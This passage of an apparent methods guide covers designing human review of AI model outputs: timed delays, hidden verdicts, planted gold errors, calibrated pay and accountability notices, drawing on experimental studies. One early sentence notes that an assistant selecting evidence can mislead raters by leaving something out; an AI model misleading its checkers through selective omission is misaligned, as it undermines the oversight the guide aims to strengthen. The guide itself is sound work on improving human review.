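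Raters also needed someone to select the evidence. They took longest when given search results without selected quotations, and their accuracy barely changed (68.7%). Another group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict, and scored lowest (64.9%), perhaps because their display contained twice as much text as any other.

The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues suggests that an assistant that selects the evidence can still mislead by leaving something out. A form that hides the verdict should therefore show quotations on both sides, where they exist, with links to the surrounding text.

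At the rates in the table, withholding the verdict would raise total accuracy only if the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, so a team that tested both displays on ordinary work might well choose the full display and miss more of the assistant's errors.

Jain and colleagues avoided this trade-off by dividing the work. They accepted the assistant's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 62% and used the majority view of several raters for the rest. Accuracy over the whole set was 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations. These results may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences and some of the raters who saw the quotations had practised in earlier rounds.

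By the final round, unaided raters had improved with practice to 74.1% accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display with the confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An assistant that helps beginners may not help the same people a few months later, or may make them less accurate.

### Choosing the settings

The length of a wait should depend on how long the check takes. A team can time unaided raters on a sample of items and see when most of them have found the relevant passage. If that takes 50 seconds for a lease, a 10-second wait will end when raters have barely begun to search, though it may be more than enough for a sentence containing one date. When items vary this much, the form can set the wait by the length of the source, or let the rater end it early by marking the passage she has found. Raters are also paid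 while they wait, which is a reason not to use a wait on every item.

The designer must decide what triggers a delay or hides the answer. The trigger could be low model confidence, but raters may learn that a delay means the model is probably wrong, and could then reject delayed answers without reading them. Also delaying a random share of high-confidence answers would make a delay a less reliable sign of error. Comparing those answers with similar ones shown immediately would measure the effect of the delay.

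The question and source should stay on the screen during the wait and after the answer appears, so that the rater can check the answer against them. If the form hides a suggestion, its colours, icons and order of quotations should not reveal the verdict.

Each choice can fail in a way that should show up in the data. The patterns below are inferences from how the designs work. A team would need items with known answers to detect most of them.

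| Setting | What has gone wrong | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Length of wait | Too short for the check | Raters are still searching the source when the answer appears, and over-acceptance is the same as with no wait |
| Length of wait | Too long | Scrolling stops well before the answer appears, and more raters switch tabs or abandon the item |
| Trigger: a button | Raters treat it as an extra click | Nearly all clicks come within a second or two, and accuracy matches immediate display |
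| Trigger: low model confidence | The delay has become a warning | Raters reject more delayed items, both correct and wrong, but not more of the others |
| What stays visible | The source is missing during the wait | Raters take as long after the answer appears as they would have without a wait |
| What stays visible | The quotations are one-sided | Missed errors cluster on items where the contradicting passage was not among the quotations |
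| Any delay | It has changed only the impression of quality | Acceptance of correct and wrong outputs rises or falls together, and sensitivity stays flat |

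## Planted test items and pay for calibrated judgments

To spot most of these patterns in ordinary work, a team needs some items whose correct judgment it already knows. These gold items are mixed, unmarked, into the rater's normal work. A gold item that shows a wrong output is a planted error. The team can use gold items to measure over-acceptance, and they may also reduce it, because raters see errors more often and the team can pay them for being right.

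### What attention checks miss

Many rating jobs already include attention checks, such as a line in the instructions asking the rater to tick a particular box. These catch raters who aren't reading, but a rater who reads the whole answer about the lease, finds it convincing and wrongly approves "30 days" will still pass. In Schroeder's labelling experiment, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions failed the comprehension checks about as often as annotators who didn't see them, even though the suggestions changed their labels a great deal.

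If the gold set contains only correct outputs, a rater who approves everything gets full marks. That rater still scores well on a random sample of ordinary work when most outputs are correct. The gold set therefore needs planted errors, along with enough correct outputs to reveal a rater who rejects everything.

### Building the items

The most realistic planted errors are real model mistakes that experts have confirmed. They are slow to collect, and they leave out whatever the experts overlooked. The alternative is to insert an error into a correct output. For the lease, an editor could change "60 days" to "30 days", or quote the clause that binds the landlord instead of the tenant.

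A program can produce planted test items in bulk by swapping numbers, dates and names in outputs that experts have already approved. This takes little effort, but it tends to produce only errors that are easy to program. Beck's workers missed most of the accounting errors, and a test made only of garbled figures would have made them look far better at the job than they were. The team should list the kinds of error that matter and plant some of each.

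An edit meant to plant an error can leave the answer correct. If the lease allows 30 days' notice on monthly tenancies, for example, an answer changed to "30 days" may still be right for the tenant in question. Two people should separately judge whether each edited item is wrong, record the sentence in the source that settles it, and discard the item if they disagree.

Showing the broken and correct versions of each output to different raters helps because a difference in acceptance then comes from the error and not from the topic or length of the text. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) did this with 600 X-ray images of luggage, each of which existed with and without a weapon or bomb. No screener saw both versions in the same set.

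Several recent experiments, including those of Beck, Tao and Ghosh, planted errors in AI work to measure what people checking it would accept. None tested whether regularly planting errors makes people better at catching real ones. The closest evidence comes from studies of people searching images for rare objects.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where 1% to 30% of images contained a target and one where about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was much stricter, meaning they wanted more evidence before reporting a target, but their sensitivity did not differ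 reliably. The smaller studies found the largest shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat inflated.

The problem is worse at extremely low rates. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that players were very poor at finding the rarest items in millions of rounds of a smartphone game about airport security. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at around 20% or 30%, and suggests that rarity might account for about half of the missed cancers.

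If the same holds for text, raters will miss a growing share of a model's errors as the model improves. But reading an answer differs from scanning a picture, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for raters.

The effect is also hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. They then tested planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. An ordinary block had 250 screens without feedback, and one screen in ten contained a T. Another block had 250 such screens plus 50 extra ones with feedback. For about half the students, all 50 extra screens contained a T and were scattered through the block, which raised the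 share of screens with a T from 10% to 25%. The other students saw the extra screens together in the middle of the block, and half of those screens contained a T.

Both versions led students to find more of the real, unplanted Ts. False alarms stayed at about 2% or lower, but they were so rare that a small rise would have been hard to detect. In a later experiment with 32 students and more crowded screens, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

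The gain did not carry over to other targets. In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. The 67 students whose planted targets were all Ts or all Os found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets led students to look first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but not to inspect more of the screen, which may explain the result. If a team plants only wrong numbers, raters might likewise learn to check numbers but still miss invented sources.

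### False weapons at the airport

Airport security has used planted test items in live work for 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described a new US Federal Aviation Administration system that inserted images of guns and other threats at random into screeners' X-ray displays. Many countries now require this technique, called threat image projection.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers four years of records from a European airport, with 728 screeners and 1.2 million projected threats. The system added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately revealed whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it. Similarly, if a rating interface inserts an error into an output that still needs a real rating,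 the rater needs to review the output again without that error, because finding it doesn't show whether the rest of the text is correct.

The researchers compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. A team can use planted errors to compare raters or follow a trend, but a rater who catches 90% of them may not catch 90% of the model's own mistakes.

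Every screener in these records worked with projected threats, so the records cannot show how much the projections improved detection. The claim that they improved it is based on laboratory work such as Becker's.

### How many to plant

Suppose a rater judges 20 planted errors and accepts half of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points, so her true over-acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The table shows how slowly the margin shrinks, and how long it takes to collect the judgments if she rates 100 items a day and two of them are planted errors.

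| Planted errors judged | Margin around 50% | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 10 |
| 50 | 14 points | 25 |
| 100 | 10 points | 50 |
| 400 | 5 points | 200 |

Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of airport screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough grouping, took 93 projected threats per screener in the first half-year. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for someone, took 214 on average. By the same formula, 20 threats would give a reliability of only about 0.3. A team can estimate the over-acceptance of its whole workforce within days, but it should be slow to dismiss or retrain one person over two weeks of poor scores.

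The number of planted errors also determines how common errors seem to raters. If 5 of every 100 ordinary outputs are wrong, adding five planted errors brings the share to about 10%. Bringing it to 20% takes 19 planted errors, and raters then spend almost a sixth of their time on outputs that need no rating. Becker's planted targets also took up almost a sixth of the work, while airports typically project fake threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. Neither figure comes from a test of what works best, and the right rate for text is unknown.

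### Whether to give feedback at once

Immediate feedback shows a rater what she missed while she still remembers the item. But feedback on every item can backfire when errors are rare, because nearly all of it confirms that the output was fine. In Caruso's analysis, people who learned the result after every image shifted their criterion more than people who got no feedback. Summaries after a block of images had no clear effect, but that evidence came from a single publication.

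Feedback on gold items alone avoids this problem if many of them are planted errors, since the rater then regularly gets feedback about errors. Becker and colleagues tested in a further experiment whether feedback was essential, and concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. A team could therefore give feedback on only some of its gold items. After each of these, the rater would see a short explanation, such as "The lease gives 60 days in clause 14", and would never see that item again. The team would give no feedback on the rest and use them only for measurement.

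Raters can also be told from the start which items are tests, known as "gold". *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this "visible gold" with workers who drew boxes around objects in pictures, and found a 7% improvement in box accuracy. Raters learn the standard from visible gold, but it cannot measure over-acceptance because they know they are being tested.

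### Keeping gold hidden

Raters who recognise gold items can be careful on those and careless on the rest. Airport screeners have reported detecting some projected threats because the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible flaws in about one image in six. Weapons were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but seeming to pass through a solid object made no measurable difference to detection. The researchers estimate that the badly aligned images lowered the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 12.8% to 11.7%.

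The flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray than inside a full bag. Something similar may be true of text. A false sentence stands out in a two-line answer, particularly if a person wrote it and the model wrote the rest. An editor can make it less noticeable by changing a few words of the model's own text, or by having the model rewrite the whole answer to include the false statement and then checking the result.

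Raters can also come to recognize gold items that are repeated, because they remember them and sometimes share them with one another. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, which replaced at least 10% of the images every year, the average detection rate rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned the images, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. As scores rose and became more similar, reaching the same reliability took 189 images instead of 93. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

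A rating team can test whether raters recognize gold by comparing catch rates on new and old gold of the same type. It can also tell a few raters that a batch contains gold and ask them to pick it out. If they do much better than chance, the team should make the items harder to recognize. The team doesn't need to hide that gold exists, since the airport's screeners knew about the projections.

### Paying for honest confidence

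With gold items, a team can also pay raters for accuracy. The simplest scheme pays for each correct verdict, but an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show how sure the rater was. A rater who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right will accept it, just as she would if she were certain. The team can instead ask for the probability that the output is right. The payment rule then determines whether it is in her interest to answer honestly.

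Under squared-error loss, the rater loses the square of the gap between her stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.7. If she says 0.7, her expected loss is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If a rater believes an output has a 70% chance of being right, squared-error loss gives her a reason to report 0.7. Her expected loss is then 0.21. If she reports 1.0, she loses nothing when the output is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an expected loss of 0.30. Under absolute-error loss, which doesn't square the gap between her report and the outcome, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 1.0 still has 0.30, so she does better by overstating her confidence.

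| | Says 0.7 | Says 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error loss | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Absolute-error loss | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The absolute-error rule rewards a rater for claiming to be certain whenever her belief is above 0.5. If p is her belief and q is what she says, her expected absolute loss is p + q(1 − 2p), which keeps falling as q rises towards 1. Her expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that people do best by stating their real belief. Green and Chen used it to score participants' risk predictions.

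This payment rule gives raters little incentive to avoid small misstatements of their confidence. Suppose the team pays 10 cents minus 10 cents times the squared error, and a rater is 70% confident that an output is correct. She earns 7.9 cents on average if she reports 0.7, 7.8 cents if she reports 0.8, and 7 cents if she reports 1.0. Few raters would work out for themselves that honest answers pay best, so the team should state this plainly in the instructions.

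Calibration alone is also not enough. If 75% of outputs are correct, a rater who gives every output a 0.75 probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated, even though she hasn't distinguished between them. Her average squared loss is 0.1875. Suppose another rater gives a probability of 0.95 to 60 outputs, of which 57 are correct, and 0.45 to the other 40, of which 18 are correct. She is equally well calibrated, but she earns more under the squared-error rule because separating the sound outputs from the doubtful ones reduces her loss to 0.1275.

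Honest probabilities let the team choose its own threshold for accepting an output. If a wrong acceptance does six times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the team should accept only outputs with more than a 6 in 7 chance (about 86%) of being right. The answer the rater put at 0.7 would go to a second reviewer.

### Double or nothing

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) propose a simpler rule that doesn't require workers to state probabilities. Each question has an "I'm not sure" option, and the bonus depends on a few hidden gold questions. With three gold questions, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles for each one answered correctly, up to 80 cents. Choosing "I'm not sure" on a gold question leaves the bonus unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

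If a worker has a 20-cent bonus that a correct answer would double to 40, and she is 70% sure of the next answer, answering is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 cents on average, so she should answer. If she is only 40% sure, answering is worth 16 cents, so she should skip. The break-even point is 50%. A rater choosing between "accept" and "reject" is always at least 50% sure of the likelier option, so doubling never gives her a reason to skip. To make her skip below 80%, the rule should multiply the bonus by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 for each correct answer. For a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus would then start at about 41 cents.

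Shah and Zhou prove that the doubling rule is the only one that gives workers the right incentive to answer or skip while also paying the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted gold question wrong. A worker who guesses at random on three gold questions with two options each earns 10 cents on average under this rule, compared with 40 cents under a rule that splits the 80-cent maximum equally between the questions.

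Randomly chosen gold questions can miss over-acceptance even when they catch guessing. If they are drawn from work that is 95% correct, a rater who accepts everything will get all three right 86% of the time and collect most of the bonus. She will reliably lose it only if the gold questions include planted errors.

The researchers tried the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including labelling images and transcribing speech. In each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 had the skip option with the multiplying bonus, and 35 also stated how sure they were. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, for similar or lower total pay. For the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote. In most cases, the combined answers had fewer errors with the skip option,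 often half as many or fewer.

Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary. The skip option and the payment rule changed together, so the effect of payment alone is unknown. Workers also did not see any AI output. The rule is harsh even on accurate raters. A rater who is right 90% of the time and answers every question keeps her bonus 73% of the time with three gold questions, but only 12% of the time with 20. A team could use 20 planted errors to measure a rater's performance and set her pay using a few gold items drawn at random.

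### What higher pay did to over-acceptance

The most direct test of pay is the fourth maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. They gave 114 people hard mazes and an AI's suggested exit, which was sometimes wrong. Half also saw the AI's path highlighted. Everyone earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the study and $0.50 in the other, in random order. The study paid for correct answers and did not reward people for stating their confidence honestly.

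People over-accepted less at the higher pay rate. The paper reports this effect as a coefficient of 0.93 from a statistical model (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), rather than as a difference in percentage points. If the coefficient is on the log-odds scale, as the paper's other estimates suggest, an over-acceptance rate of 50% at the lower pay would fall to about 28% at the higher pay. Highlighting the path, which made the answer easy to check, had a coefficient of 2.47, so it reduced over-acceptance much more than multiplying the pay by 50 did. Mazes are also unusually well suited to this kind of incentive, because anyone who makes the effort can find out for certain whether the exit is right.

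Shaw and Nave's bonus, which came with feedback, was also associated with less over-acceptance, while the bonuses in Beck's and Jain's experiments brought no clear improvement. The two bonuses associated with an improvement paid for every correct answer, and the other two paid only for reaching a threshold. This difference is a plausible explanation, but four studies of such different tasks cannot establish it. Ipeirotis (2011) argues that pay thresholds give good workers no incentive to do more than pass and cause decent workers to lose their jobs, and recommends paying in proportion to measured quality.

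### When the gold answer is wrong or unknown

Raters will dispute some gold answers, and sometimes they will be right. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect rater has a 64% chance of at least one undeserved failure in 20 items. Under double or nothing with three gold questions, she would lose her bonus 14% of the time. Raters need a way to contest a result, and if a challenge succeeds, the team should withdraw the item and restore the pay. An item that the best raters keep failing probably has a wrong answer, and someone should check it before any more pay depends on it. Gold items work best for statements that a source plainly contradicts and poorly for matters of taste.

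Even when nobody knows the correct answer to a task, the team can sometimes create an output that is certainly wrong. A programmer can alter code that passes its tests until it fails one, which plants an error even if the raters could not have written the code. For a forecast, the team can wait for the outcome. For a poem, the team can plant only breaches of the request, such as 13 lines where the user asked for 14, and these do little to test whether raters can judge poetry. Test items cannot measure how well raters catch errors that no one on the team would recognise.

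The team can check whether its planted errors are too easy by having experts re-examine a random sample of ordinary outputs that raters accepted. If raters catch 90% of the planted errors but the experts find many mistakes in the accepted outputs, the planted errors are too easy or too unlike the real ones.

### Raters who learn to suspect everything

Raters who see many planted errors may start rejecting good outputs. Raters require more evidence before flagging an error when errors are rare, so planting many should lower that threshold. The airport system could not detect this change because its records did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. A rating team can detect it by including correct outputs among the test items and giving them equal weight in the pay.

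Paying raters for calibration on gold items can make them underconfident on ordinary work if the gold items contain more errors. Suppose 95% of ordinary outputs are correct but only half of the gold items are, and correct outputs look sound four times as often as wrong ones. An output that looks sound then has an almost 99% chance of being correct in ordinary work, but an 80% chance among gold items. If only gold items affect a rater's pay and she cannot tell which they are, she earns most by reporting 80% confidence, which is too low for ordinary work.

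The team could count each correct gold item 19 times as heavily as each planted error, which would restore the ordinary proportions. But missing a planted error would then barely reduce the rater's pay. It may be better to keep the stronger incentive and correct the stated probabilities afterwards. If a rater gives a 0.8 probability that an item is correct, the odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying by 19 gives 76 to 1, or almost 99%. This correction assumes that raters have adjusted fully to the proportion of planted errors in the gold items, so the team should test it against the experts' sample of ordinary work.

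## Telling raters they will have to answer for their judgments

An accountability prompt tells raters that they will have to explain or defend their judgments. This gives them a reason besides pay to get those judgments right, and is meant to keep them from shifting responsibility to the model. In Skitka's first simulator experiment, students who felt more strongly that the computer aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong directives. The correlation was 0.66 among 39 students, but it does not show that feeling less responsible caused the errors.

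Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by asking who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. A team writing a prompt must also decide when to tell raters they will be accountable. Suppose a rater reads this on the form before she opens a tenant's lease: "After this batch, a reviewer will pick three of your ratings and ask what you checked." She knows before she starts that she will have to explain her checks to the reviewer, and the only consequence is a conversation. "You are responsible for accuracy" is a weaker notice because it doesn't mention anyone who will ask about her ratings. Wilkins (2019) makes the same distinction in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, defining responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself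 to others.

### Why the listener's views matter

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. As Wilkins summarises the review, accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that helps requires an audience whom people respect but whose views they do not know, and people must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

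The theory behind this assumes that people avoid mental effort where they can. Agreeing is easiest when they know what the listener thinks. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, which makes them examine their own view. If they have already committed to a position, they spend their effort defending it.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested these predictions with 325 people and four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded discussion with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown to them. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity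 from 1 to 7, where 1 means seeing only one side of an issue and 3 means recognising at least two.

| Expected to justify opinions to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex ways when they expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know, but only if they had not yet taken a position. Accountability made thinking simpler among people who had already taken one. People who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and who knew the listener's views, shifted towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when they expected to talk to a liberal and 4.37 when they expected to talk to a conservative,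 compared with 4.80 for people who expected no discussion.

The experiment had no right answers, so it cannot show that complex thinking is more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates, but also one in which it made people more easily distracted by information of little value. A rater who considers every clause of the lease may give too much weight to one that doesn't matter.

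*The social context of accountability* also reports evidence of conformity in a rating task, though the 191 women in the study rated an interviewer's performance, not model outputs. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward for accuracy. Half were also told that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Those who were both accountable and aware of the supervisor's view gave more unfavourable ratings. If raters know that a reviewer dislikes a model, accountability could make them reject more of its answers, including correct ones.

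Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience. Raters also need to know the guidelines, so a reviewer's standards cannot be completely hidden from them. But a team can still keep raters from learning what the reviewer thinks of the model or of a particular answer. It can rotate reviewers and have them ask for the rater's reasoning before giving their own opinion.

Early notice may not be enough in a solve-first workflow. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, everyone knew whether they would be accountable before taking a position, yet those who took one before writing their thoughts still became defensive. A rater who locks in a first answer has also committed to a position. If she expects to defend "60 days" to a reviewer, she may resist a correct model answer even more than the radiologists who rarely revised their diagnoses. The notice should therefore say that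 the reviewer will ask about her final rating and will not count a changed answer against her. This is an inference from an experiment on opinions, so a rating team would need to test it.

### Students, pilots and automated aids

The strongest support for accountability as a remedy for over-acceptance comes from another flight simulation. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) required participants to justify their strategies and results. These participants followed fewer wrong directives, missed fewer events that the aid had failed to flag, and performed better overall, which suggests that accountability did more than make them generally suspicious of the aid.

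The effect of accountability also seems to depend on what people are accountable for. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. Both goals give people a reason to check the gauges, whereas a rater who expects questions only about her speed has a reason to skip source material such as a lease.

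*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a second experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 students did a simulated task of telling friends from enemies, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The result is for total errors, so it does not show how many came from following the aid.

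Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots flew simulated flights in an automated cockpit, where they could miss events or follow wrong automated cues. Telling some of them that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

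The researchers found this second pattern after the experiment, when they compared pilots by how accountable they reported feeling. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments whatever they are told, so the pattern cannot show that a notice would produce the same behaviour. The pilots may have differed from the students because pilots already answer for their decisions at work, and a further demand in a simulator adds little. Paid raters probably vary in this too. A new recruit on a crowdwork site may never have had to explain a rating, while a doctor who reviews medical answers may already hold herself to a professional standard.

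It is also unclear whether accountability works on remote raters. Wilkins notes that in earlier experiments a researcher was present as an authority figure. To test accountability without one, Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that the study was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in the resources they shared and in the scores of both the player and the partner, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or on any of six workload measures. The comparison is a poor model for a rating job, since people who think nobody is recording their work have an unusual reason to be careless. A fair control group would know that the team keeps their ratings but would not expect an interview.

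### Adding a second person

A team might hope to create accountability by having two people look at each output. Skitka's second simulator experiment tested a similar arrangement. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch for events while working through two-digit multiplication problems. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

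Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a drop of about one in the number of wrong directives followed, but it could have missed a smaller drop. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more.

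A partner may not help, because people tend to make less effort on a shared task, a tendency Skitka described as social loafing. In one earlier experiment, people watched for brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Cummings therefore recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision.

Several raters can still judge the same output, as long as they work separately and each answers for their own rating. The crew experiment is more relevant to raters who share a screen and give one final verdict, because each can assume that the other has read the lease.

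Instructions to verify did not replace accountability either. In training, some students were told that they *must* verify every directive and others only that they could, but neither instruction made them answer to anyone for what they had checked. Like the word "Verify" on the screen, the stronger instruction had no significant effect. Students who received it followed an average of 3.31 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could verify.

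### When the review is about AI use

Accountability can also reduce accuracy if it covers the wrong behaviour. For *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 Americans through Prolific to label 50 blurred images each, using 16 categories such as knife, oven and truck. After each choice, they saw an image-recognition model's suggestion and could switch to it if it differed from their own. Almog told them, truthfully, that the model was right 85% of the time. Participants earned $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct, so their only financial reason to follow or reject the model was to be accurate.

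Everyone had to join a video call of one or two minutes after the task. Half expected only to learn whether they had won the bonus. The other half expected the researcher to first review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that with the average participant's rate. They would not have to explain themselves, and the wording did not suggest that switching was good or bad.

| | Call about the bonus only | Call also reviews AI use |
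|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People who expected a review of their AI use switched to the AI's suggestion 4.5 percentage points less often and were 2.7 points less accurate, both statistically significant differences. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, and they took about as long to respond, so the loss came from the decision whether to switch. Keeping an answer instead of switching could lose at most one correct answer, so roughly 60% or more of the missing switches (2.7 ÷ 4.5) must have been to correct suggestions. Under-acceptance evidently rose. Almog does not report acceptance of wrong suggestions separately, so over-acceptance may have fallen too, but not by enough to make up for the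 loss.

The people facing a review also felt worse about the task. Of the 110 people in this group, 42 felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who expected to hear only about the bonus. In the review group, 38 strongly agreed that they had used the AI well, compared with 55 in the other group. Almog attributes this to people caring how they looked to the researcher, even though they would not meet again and the researcher's opinion could not affect their pay.

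The effect was 9.6 points larger among non-white participants than among white participants, whose use of the AI hardly changed. Almog describes this analysis as exploratory, and each group was fairly small. If the pattern holds, though, a notice about AI use would lower some raters' measured accuracy more than others', for reasons unrelated to skill.

Both groups expected a video call, so the difference came from what the researcher would review. Showing raters how often they agree with the AI, next to the average, puts similar pressure on them. In a company that encourages AI use, that pressure might even lead raters to accept more suggestions, since Almog notes that people can also worry about looking resistant to new technology. Either way, the rater has no better reason to find out whether the suggestion is right. When Skitka's team made people answer for their results and strategies,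 errors fell. No experiment has compared the two kinds of review, but the difference between them is a good reason to measure agreement privately and hold raters accountable for accuracy or for their checks.

### Asking about the result or the reasoning

Accountability for accuracy is a form of outcome accountability, where the reviewer asks whether a rating was right. In process accountability, the reviewer asks how the rater reached it. Process accountability seems fairer for hard items, because a careful rater can still get them wrong.

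The evidence for process accountability, which requires people to justify how they reach a judgment, is mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reported three studies in which people combined several clues into a judgment. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the clues had to be read in combination. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found no benefit. Checking an answer's dates and figures against a lease resembles the simple tasks more than deciding whether a long piece of legal advice is sound does, so asking raters to justify their process seems more promising for checking those details.

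Tetlock and Mellers write that process reviews can become a ritual in which people spend their effort on looking rigorous, and that outcome reviews tempt people to improve the score instead of the work. When division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, they changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth. A rater who can choose her own items could similarly avoid the difficult ones.

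Either kind of review can also change the criterion without improving sensitivity. Tetlock and Mellers describe three equally skilled forecasters who need different amounts of evidence before raising an alarm, because they expect different mistakes to get them into trouble. If a rating team only asks about errors that raters approved, raters will learn that rejecting an answer is safe.

### Writing the notice

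The wordings below are examples. The predicted problems follow from the experiments and have not themselves been tested on raters of language-model outputs.

| Notice | What the rater answers for | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| "A reviewer will pick some of your ratings and ask what you checked in the source." | Looking at the evidence | Raters may collect quotations without weighing them |
| "A reviewer will recheck some answers you accepted and some you rejected, and discuss any mistakes with you." | Accuracy in both directions | Raters may feel blamed for items that were too hard |
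| "We will ask you about every wrong answer you approve." | Over-acceptance only | Raters may reject anything doubtful |
| "We will compare how often you agree with the AI with the average rater." | Use of the AI | Raters may aim for a respectable rate |
| "The product manager thinks this model makes too many mistakes and will read your ratings." | Matching a known opinion | Raters may find fault to please the manager |
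| "You are responsible for the quality of your ratings." | Nothing that anyone will ask about | Raters may ignore it |

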